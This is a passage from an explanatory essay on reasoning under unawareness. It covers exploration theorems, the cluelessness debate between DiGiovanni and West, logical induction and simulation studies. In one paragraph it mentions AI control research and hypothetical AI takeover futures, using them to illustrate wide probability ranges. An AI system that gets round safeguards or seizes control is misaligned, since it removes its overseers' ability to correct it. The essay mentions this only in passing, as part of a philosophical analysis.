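where S is the number of states and A the number of actions, ignoring constants and logarithms. The first two terms also appear in the limit for the algorithm they adapted, which knows all the states from the start. The third term is the price of unawareness. No term grows faster than the square root of T, so the average regret per episode eventually falls to zero.

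The third term can still be much larger than the first. The ratio of the third to the first is √(HS/A), so the two are comparable only if the number of actions is at least the number of states times the number of steps. A problem with 100 states and 10 steps would need 1,000 actions to meet this condition. With 4 actions, the third term is about 16 times the first.

### The homeland condition

The proof assumes that, with high probability, no undiscovered state is worth more than the average of the known ones. Zhu and colleagues call this the homeland condition. They compare the agent to a spacecraft leaving its home planet, and describe exploration as a mission with high risks and high gains.

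The algorithm needs this condition because it is optimistic, meaning that it keeps each estimate at or above the true value. This makes learning efficient because the agent does not give up on a good option too soon. If a new state is worth more than the average, its first estimate may be too low, and the agent may neglect routes that lead to it.

The condition holds in the beach example because mist is no better than the average for either action, but it is a strong assumption in general. A spacecraft crew that believed it would have little reason to explore. The homeland condition gives the agent substantial information about undiscovered states, although Zhu and colleagues present the average as a choice that respects the agent's complete lack of information. The condition also becomes stricter each time the agent discovers a state worth less than the average. Suppose the known states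 are worth 6, 4 and 2, so that nothing undiscovered may be worth more than 4. If the agent then finds a state worth 1, the average falls to 3.25, and everything still undiscovered must be worth no more than that. The limit can never rise, because a discovery that raised the average would break the condition.

Zhu and colleagues could avoid the condition by giving each new state the highest possible value, as RMAX does with anything untried. This estimate can't be too low, but it may lead the agent to spend more time on new states that turn out to be worthless or, worse, to return to dangerous ones.

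A second assumption, at least as restrictive, is that every action in every state has some minimum chance of leading to any other state. With 10 steps per episode, 10,000 episodes and a 5% allowance for failure, that chance must be at least 0.4% per step. The agent then has at most a 1.7% chance of missing a given state in its first 100 episodes. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the agent will probably know every state by then, although a 1.7% chance for each of 200 states could still leave about three undiscovered. More importantly, the assumption excludes states that are very rare or hard to reach. Unless learning lasts far longer, the model rules out an event with a one-in-a-million chance per step, yet such an event could dominate the policy-maker's decision about the stratosphere.

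### A world that does not stand still

The agents of Halpern, Innes and Zhu all lack a complete list of states and actions, but a complete, fixed list exists in each case. The theorems show that the agent will eventually behave almost as well as one that had the list from the start. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that this kind of assumption hides an important part of intelligence, the ability to succeed, or at least fail gracefully, in situations nobody could have foreseen.

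Lehman and colleagues take the term "Knightian uncertainty" from the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty that cannot be measured. They mainly criticize reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward. Its standard models assume that the world will be the same after training as during it, that episodes have definite ends, and that nothing beyond a certain time matters. They argue that training hard on these assumptions can make an agent more fragile, because the agent does best in training by relying on them. They compare this with the mortgage crisis of 2007, which they attribute partly to models that assumed risky loans would not all fail together.

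Biological evolution has no such model, yet it produces creatures that can cope with surprises. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels travelled from Europe to North America's Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks. Nothing in their history had prepared them for these lakes, but they spread rapidly and displaced native species. Lehman and colleagues call evolution's method "diversify and filter". It keeps producing different ways of living, and the ones that fail disappear. Machine learning mostly follows a method they call "anticipate and train", in which designers collect the problems they can think of, train one policy on them, and hope it will generalise.

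A defender of current methods can reply that large systems trained on very varied data do generalise to problems their designers never listed. Lehman and colleagues consider this reply and think it optimistic to expect robustness as a by-product. Their examples of fragile systems date from January 2025 or earlier and are weak evidence about today's systems, because AI has improved so quickly since then. The point about the models doesn't depend on those examples, since a trained system may cope well with a surprise even if the theory behind its training didn't allow for one.

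The criticism also applies to some theories more than others. The designs in this section drop the assumption that the agent's list is complete, but still assume a fixed world. Infra-Bayesian guarantees hold even if the world changes in ways the agent can't describe, but they require a list of possible outcomes. Neither approach allows for both an incomplete list and a changing world. Lehman and colleagues care most about this case, because people keep adding new products, technologies and ideas to the world.

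It is less clear that evolution offers a better method. Evolution works by eliminating whatever fails to survive, and we notice the zebra mussel because it survived. A company can test many designs and drop the ones that fail, but the policy-maker can't do this with the stratosphere because there is only one. Lehman and colleagues also rely on the idea that whatever has lasted a long time is likely to last longer. This has the same problem as the Good–Turing estimate, because surviving past surprises is a good sign only if future surprises resemble them.

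Evolution copes with novelty without representing it. An engineer who copied its method would have to decide how much of her budget to give to designs that look worse than the best one so far. If she were certain that she had foreseen everything, she would have no reason to keep the worse-looking ones as a precaution. She therefore has to represent the possibility of something unforeseen when she sets the budget, even if none of her agents can.

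## Whether unawareness is unfinished reasoning, and what follows for long-range choices

The policy-maker deciding whether to cool the planet had to value side effects that nobody has thought of, guided only by the mixed record of earlier technologies. People who want to do as much good as possible for everyone, including everyone who will ever live, face the same problem on a far larger scale. Many belong to the effective altruism movement, which studies how to help others most with limited time and money. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) argues that unawareness leaves them with no reason based on this aim to prefer any action to any other. *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) replies that much of what we call unawareness is reasoning we have not finished, and that we can estimate how much is left. West's essay appeared during the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week*,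 an online event in August 2026 for responses to DiGiovanni.

### Options too coarse to compare

According to DiGiovanni, someone who prefers action A to action B because of their total consequences must in some sense expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value. Someone who understands the consequences too coarsely has no basis for expecting the idealised self to rank A above B, below it or equal to it. DiGiovanni holds that we understand the consequences of any two actions this coarsely, and concludes that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer one to the other.

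The argument does not apply to more immediate goals. The woman at the beach understands roughly how the weather affects a day out, and people have made many similar decisions successfully. The argument also does not rule out other reasons for acting, such as compassion or a rule against lying.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, states the argument using sets of probability functions. A hypothesis such as "an AI with values unlike ours takes over" covers many futures, some much better than others. The AI might turn everything within reach into paperclips, or it might leave humans 1% of it. One probability function may make the paperclip future four times as likely as the other, and another function may do the reverse. If the evidence favours neither function, DiGiovanni keeps both. Option A is better than option B only if it has a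 higher expected value under every function in the set. If some functions favour A and others favour B, the two options are incomparable.

DiGiovanni applies this to research on AI control, which develops safeguards meant to work even if an AI system tries to get round them. Such research might lower the probability of a permanent AI takeover by 2 percentage points, or raise it by 1 point if, for example, companies become complacent. It might raise the probability of a lasting future under benevolent humans by 1 point, or lower it by half a point. DiGiovanni calls these figures wild guesses and says nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. Even if we count a benevolent human future as worth 1 and every other future as worth nothing, the research is worth between −0.005 and 0.01, which makes it incomparable with doing nothing.

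Incomparable options are not equally good. If they were, adding a guaranteed gain of 0.001 to the research would make it the better option. Here the gain only shifts the range to between −0.004 and 0.011, which still includes negative and positive values, so the options remain incomparable.

The catch-all is one reason for such wide ranges. When someone thinks of a new way her project could backfire, she should revise her view of what else she may have missed, but it is unclear by how much. She also has no reason to think the possibilities she knows about are a fair sample. Her taste for action or aversion to risk may affect which arguments for or against a project come to mind, and much depends on what she happens to read. Some critics suggest that unknown benefits and harms cancel out on average. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing which are larger is no reason to treat them as exactly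 equal, and that the next discovery would upset the balance anyway.

The other reason is that people's verdicts have been reversed before. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future, and who might have spread Christianity by force and never considered hastening the scientific revolution. DiGiovanni argues by induction from such cases that we have probably also missed considerations that would reverse our verdicts.

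The rule for comparing options is so strict that even a range from −0.001 to 0.1, which is nearly all positive, leaves two options incomparable. DiGiovanni therefore only has to show that at least one defensible probability function predicts net harm, not that harm is likely. DiGiovanni objects to averaging the functions because the weights would be as arbitrary as a single guess.

### Knowing the facts but not the conclusion

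West considers a campaign to persuade people to stop eating beef. Suppose a campaigner knows that people who give up beef partly switch to eating smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days on factory farms for each calorie they provide. Someone then points out that her campaign may increase the total days animals spend on factory farms. She has learned no new fact, yet it seems right for her to change her mind.

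DiGiovanni takes a reversal like this as evidence of how much the campaigner's model leaves out. West says the campaigner already had the facts and only needed to do the computation that combines them. Grant and Quiggin's econometrician was in the same position before she noticed that openness to trade might explain Hong Kong's growth.

Philosophers call this limitation logical non-omniscience, which means not knowing everything that follows from what one knows. Standard probability theory does not allow for it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, because a necessary truth follows from anything. A claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of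 the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, she must give it probability zero. Yet a person who has not calculated the digit would sensibly say 10%.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner, called a logical inductor, that can assign a probability such as 10% to a sentence not yet proved or disproved. It gives a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises these probabilities day by day, while a separate program slowly proves theorems. Each probability is treated as the price of a share that pays 1 if the sentence is true. The prices must not allow any trader whose strategy a computer can work out in polynomial time to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this condition.

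If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 0.3 and 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must settle. If nobody can quickly predict distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" must approach 0.1. If the inductor kept pricing sentences at 0.4 while expecting to price them at 0.6 later, a trader could keep buying now and selling later. So in the long run, today's price matches the price the inductor expects to set after more thought. West borrows this last property.

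### A limit on the chance of changing one's mind

Let V\* be how much more the idealised self would value A than B, and let v be the agent's current estimate of it. If v is positive, she ranks A first. West assumes that a rational agent cannot predict which way further thought will move v. The agent's successive estimates then form a martingale, as her probabilities do under Awareness Reflection.

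She may still expect v to move. West defines R as the total squared movement she expects from all further thought. Suppose two considerations remain. The first will move v up or down by 0.8 and the second by 0.6, with up and down equally likely each time. R is then 0.8² + 0.6² = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. If v is now 3, it will end at 4.4, 3.2, 2.8 or 1.6. The variance of these four results, which is their average squared distance from 3, is also 1. R and the variance are always equal for a martingale, because one movement gives no clue to the direction of the next.

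A standard result called Cantelli's inequality then limits the probability that unlimited thought would reverse her ranking:

P(flip) ≤ 1/(1 + v²/R).

With v = 3 and R = 1, this is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. In the example, none of the four results is negative, so the true probability is zero. The limit is cautious because it assumes nothing about the pattern of movement, and some patterns do reach it. For instance, if V\* has a 10% chance of being 0 and a 90% chance of being 3⅓, its average is again 3 and its variance is again 1. If the possible results followed a bell curve instead, the chance of a reversal would be only about 0.1%.

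| Expected squared movement, R | Limit on the chance of a flip, with v = 3 |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.80 |

West proposes that the agent keep thinking until the limit falls below some tolerance, such as 1%, and then act. The agent is still uncertain about the facts, perhaps hugely, but West thinks ordinary expected utility theory can handle that.

The theorem needs a single value of v, which DiGiovanni says the agent lacks. Suppose one function in her set gives v = 3 and another gives v = −3, both with R = 1. Each function implies at most a 10% chance that further thought would reverse its own ranking, yet the two rank the actions in opposite ways. West hopes that an agent who has controlled her unawareness will have less reason to use a set of functions. But the agent must choose one estimate before she can calculate the limit, so the calculation cannot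 show that she was entitled to a single estimate.

### Estimating how much thinking is left

The limit is also only as reliable as the agent's estimate of R, which she has to base on how her past thinking went. West suggests a stick-breaking model, which statisticians also use to describe the Dirichlet process behind the Ewens rule. It treats the total squared movement as a stick, and each consideration breaks off part of what is left. If four considerations have produced squared movements of 16, 8, 4 and 2, and each took half of what was left, about 2 remains. With v = 6, the chance of a flip is then at most 1/(1 + 36/2), or about 5%.

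A surprise can undo this progress. If the next squared movement is 16 instead of 1, her estimate jumps by 4, to either 10 or 2. If she now expects future squared movements to total 16, the limit rises to 14% if her estimate is 10 and to 80% if it is 2. West's model therefore accounts for past reversals, as DiGiovanni's induction does, and lets the agent measure their effect.

But the method works only if large considerations tend to come early. West calls the required order size-biased, meaning that a consideration with twice the effect is twice as likely to come up next. Suppose ten considerations remain, and one accounts for 91 units of squared movement while the other nine account for 1 unit each. In size-biased order, the chance that the large one is still missing after five considerations is about one in 600,000. In random order, it is one half, and an agent who has met five small considerations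 may expect five more like them. With v = 10, she would then take R to be 5 and put the limit at about 5%, when the true R is 95 and the limit is 49%.

In the woman's diary, common weather tends to appear before rare weather because it occurs on more days. Nothing similar ensures that an important argument comes to mind before a trivial one. West responds that people can tell roughly which considerations are likely to change their minds, and look at those first. Someone choosing between two research projects will think early about how quickly she could finish each, and only much later about which one her friend Bob finds cooler.

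West accepts that Bob's opinion could turn out to matter most, for example if he becomes a powerful politician, but says the agent was still right to leave it until last, given her inaccurate model of the world. This reply changes the meaning of the limit, V\*, which was supposed to be the verdict of an idealised self who takes everything into account, including Bob's career. If the agent's ordering is reliable only within her own model, she can at most conclude that more thought within that model is unlikely to change her ranking, whereas DiGiovanni's argument requires an expectation about the idealised self.

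Past cases could show whether people notice large considerations early. If people often noticed them late, we should find many who had thought hard about a question and then noticed something decisive that they could have worked out long before. West knows of few such cases, and says the most convincing reversals came from facts nobody had at the time.

West and DiGiovanni discussed the evidence in an August 2026 online exchange, *What’s the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip*. DiGiovanni's examples include early warnings about the dangers of advanced AI, which may have drawn people into building it. West replied that people knew of this risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had named the general problem an "attention hazard" in 2011, and West recalled hearing the objection at a conference in 2015. People had also discussed the switch from beef to smaller animals since about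 2007. West therefore thinks people misjudged risks they were aware of. DiGiovanni answered that people were only vaguely aware of the risks and gave them too little weight because they had not thought through how the harm would happen.

Which description is right makes little difference for estimating R. If further thought about known facts would have reversed a ranking, the reversal counts as movement whether or not people had a name for the risk. The estimate depends on how large such movements are and how late they come, and the exchange does not settle either. The examples also come from a young movement, and West agrees that a lack of reversals so far does not mean that none will come.

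### Missing concepts and missing computations

One participant in the same exchange offered an earlier example, the alchemists who are said to have discovered gunpowder while seeking eternal life. It is hard to see how they could have predicted modern warfare by reasoning from what they knew. In such cases, including Columbus's, the agent lacks a concept or a fact that more computing time would not supply.

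Logical inductors have the same limit. On any given day, an inductor has priced only a finite number of sentences and counts the rest as zero. It prices more over time, but they all belong to the language it started with. If that language has no term for mist, the inductor will never price a sentence about mist, however long it runs. A defender of West could reply that people build many new concepts out of old ones, and that computation may be enough to reach these. This would extend West's account to some conceptual discoveries, though not to those that depend on encountering something new in the world.

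The theory of logical induction doesn't supply R either. Garrabrant and colleagues say that its guarantees hold only in the limit or after a very long time, and that their algorithm wastes resources and does not decide what to think about next. An agent with a week to decide needs to know how much her estimate will change after that week. To rely on size-biased order, she also has to choose well what to think about first.

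West uses chess to show that the approach can work in practice. A beginner may want to take a pawn with her bishop. A better player notices a pinned knight, one that cannot move without exposing a more valuable piece, and sees that the capture is a blunder. The beginner had every fact she needed, because the rules and the position determine the consequences of every move. How long Stockfish, the leading chess program, searches depends partly on how often its preferred move has changed. In one search that West describes, the preferred move changed from a knight move to a bishop move in the 16th round, so the program continued. The preferred move changed back to the knight move in the 18th round and was still the same in the 20th, when the program stopped and played it.

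In a comment on the essay, Pedro Afonso objected that modern chess programs have trained on so many games that most new positions resemble ones from their training, and that the programs can fail badly when a position does not. He argued that we can't assume the future will resemble the past in this way. West replied that Cantelli's inequality still holds in unfamiliar situations, but accepted that the estimate of R may not, and that some scepticism about the estimate is reasonable.

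That concession matters because all the practical content is in R. Stockfish's designers can play thousands of games with different stopping rules and keep the one that wins most, but nobody can do this for choices about the distant future. West proposes a useful test, varying the program's settings to see how much worse it plays. If the stopping rule works only after fine tuning, the analogy with choices where such tuning is impossible is weak. Even if the rule worked well across many settings, that would not help with missing concepts, since a chess program starts with the complete rules of the game.

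### Does acting on a best guess work better?

Other critics argue from practice. Some say that everyone has to choose something, so nobody can really treat options as incomparable. DiGiovanni replies that being forced to choose does not give anyone an impartial reason for the choice. Some also say that people who use precise probabilities make better decisions. DiGiovanni asks how they measure "better". If they mean a higher average score over many past decisions, they are already assuming a precise way to weight those decisions, and assuming that the present one resembles them.

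*The Learning Trap* (Pandori, 2026) uses simulations to try to get past this disagreement. Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code, and Pandori chose the line of argument and reproduced the results. In the main simulation, an agent has 500 steps, and at each one it can choose one of ten projects or a safe option worth zero. The projects' true values come from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half are harmful. Each time the agent tries a project, it sees the project's value plus a random error.

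One agent is an ordinary Bayesian with a single prior. Two others share a set of priors in which a project's expected value ranges from −1.5 to 1.5. Of these two, the cautious agent acts only if a project's expected value is above zero under every prior, and the free-picking agent chooses at random among the options that no other option clearly beats. A fourth agent always picks a project at random.

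| Agent | Average total value, 300 runs |
|---|---|
| Single prior | 661 |
| Set of priors, picks freely | 670 |
| Set of priors, acts only when sure | 0 |
| Always picks at random | about 0 |

An agent that knew the best project from the start would average about 770. The cautious agent never acts in any run, because its range for every project starts out spanning zero and can narrow only if it tries something. After n tries of a project, the range's width is 12/(n + 4), so it falls from 3 to 1 after eight tries. Seven tries with an average result of 1 would have been enough to make a project look good even under the most pessimistic prior. The free-picking agent gets this evidence by accident. It starts with eleven options it cannot rank, has fewer than two left on average after 100 steps, and ends with one.

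The cautious agent's design guarantees the zero, regardless of the number of runs. The simulation does show that an agent can refuse to rank options and still do well, provided it sees the results of what it tries. In another simulation, the agent chooses once between two options with equal and opposite values and never sees the result. Over 200,000 trials, a best guess did no better than a coin toss. Pandori concedes that DiGiovanni's argument is correct in such cases.

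In the last model, an agent decides whether to enter unfamiliar territory. Staying at home is worth 1 per step. With probability p, the new territory is worth 2 per step; otherwise the first visit is worth -50 and the agent goes home. Over T steps, exploring gains T if it goes well and loses 51 if it goes badly (the 50 lost on the visit plus the 1 that step would have been worth at home). Exploring is therefore better if p is above 51/(T + 51), which is 0.84 for 10 steps and 0.09 for 500. If the agent can say only that p is between 0.15 and 0.9, exploring is better for every p in that range once T is above 289, so the two policies are comparable by DiGiovanni's own rule.

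DiGiovanni made three objections in a comment. First, the unawareness argument does not support doing nothing, since nobody can rank inaction against the other options either, and people can choose on other moral grounds. Second, an agent who explores may discover new considerations but still miss some that determine whether an action is good or bad. Third, nobody knows T. If the agent knows only that T is between 50 and 500, exploring loses about 36 on average when p is 0.15 and T is 50, and gains about 445 when p is 0.9 and T is 500, so the policies are incomparable again. Pandori accepted the point about inaction and attributed the rest of the disagreement to different views of how much people can learn about the long term.

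The model also assumes that the agent can retreat from a bad discovery, so it loses value only once. Under this assumption, a long future favours exploration. Suppose instead that a bad discovery permanently lowers the value of every step by 2, as a change to the climate might. Exploring then gains T with probability p and loses 2T otherwise, so it is better only if p is above two thirds, however large T is.

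### What a person who rejects the argument should do

Many people respond to DiGiovanni's conclusion by carrying on as if it were false. DiGiovanni points out that this doesn't settle what they should do, which depends on where the argument fails. If it is legitimate to set aside the consequences they can't compare, the remaining reasons may favour causes with near-term effects. If they should instead form a best guess about all the consequences, they have to include as many speculative considerations as they can, and can't simply return to the projects they already liked. If some cautious step is justified despite the argument, such as saving money until the situation is clearer, they should take it.

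West's account favours forming a best guess, but only after enough thought to make R small compared with v². West admits that R may never become that small. If each day's thinking brings another large reversal, R stays large, the upper limit on the chance of a flip stays near 1, and the agent has no more guidance than DiGiovanni's range would give her.
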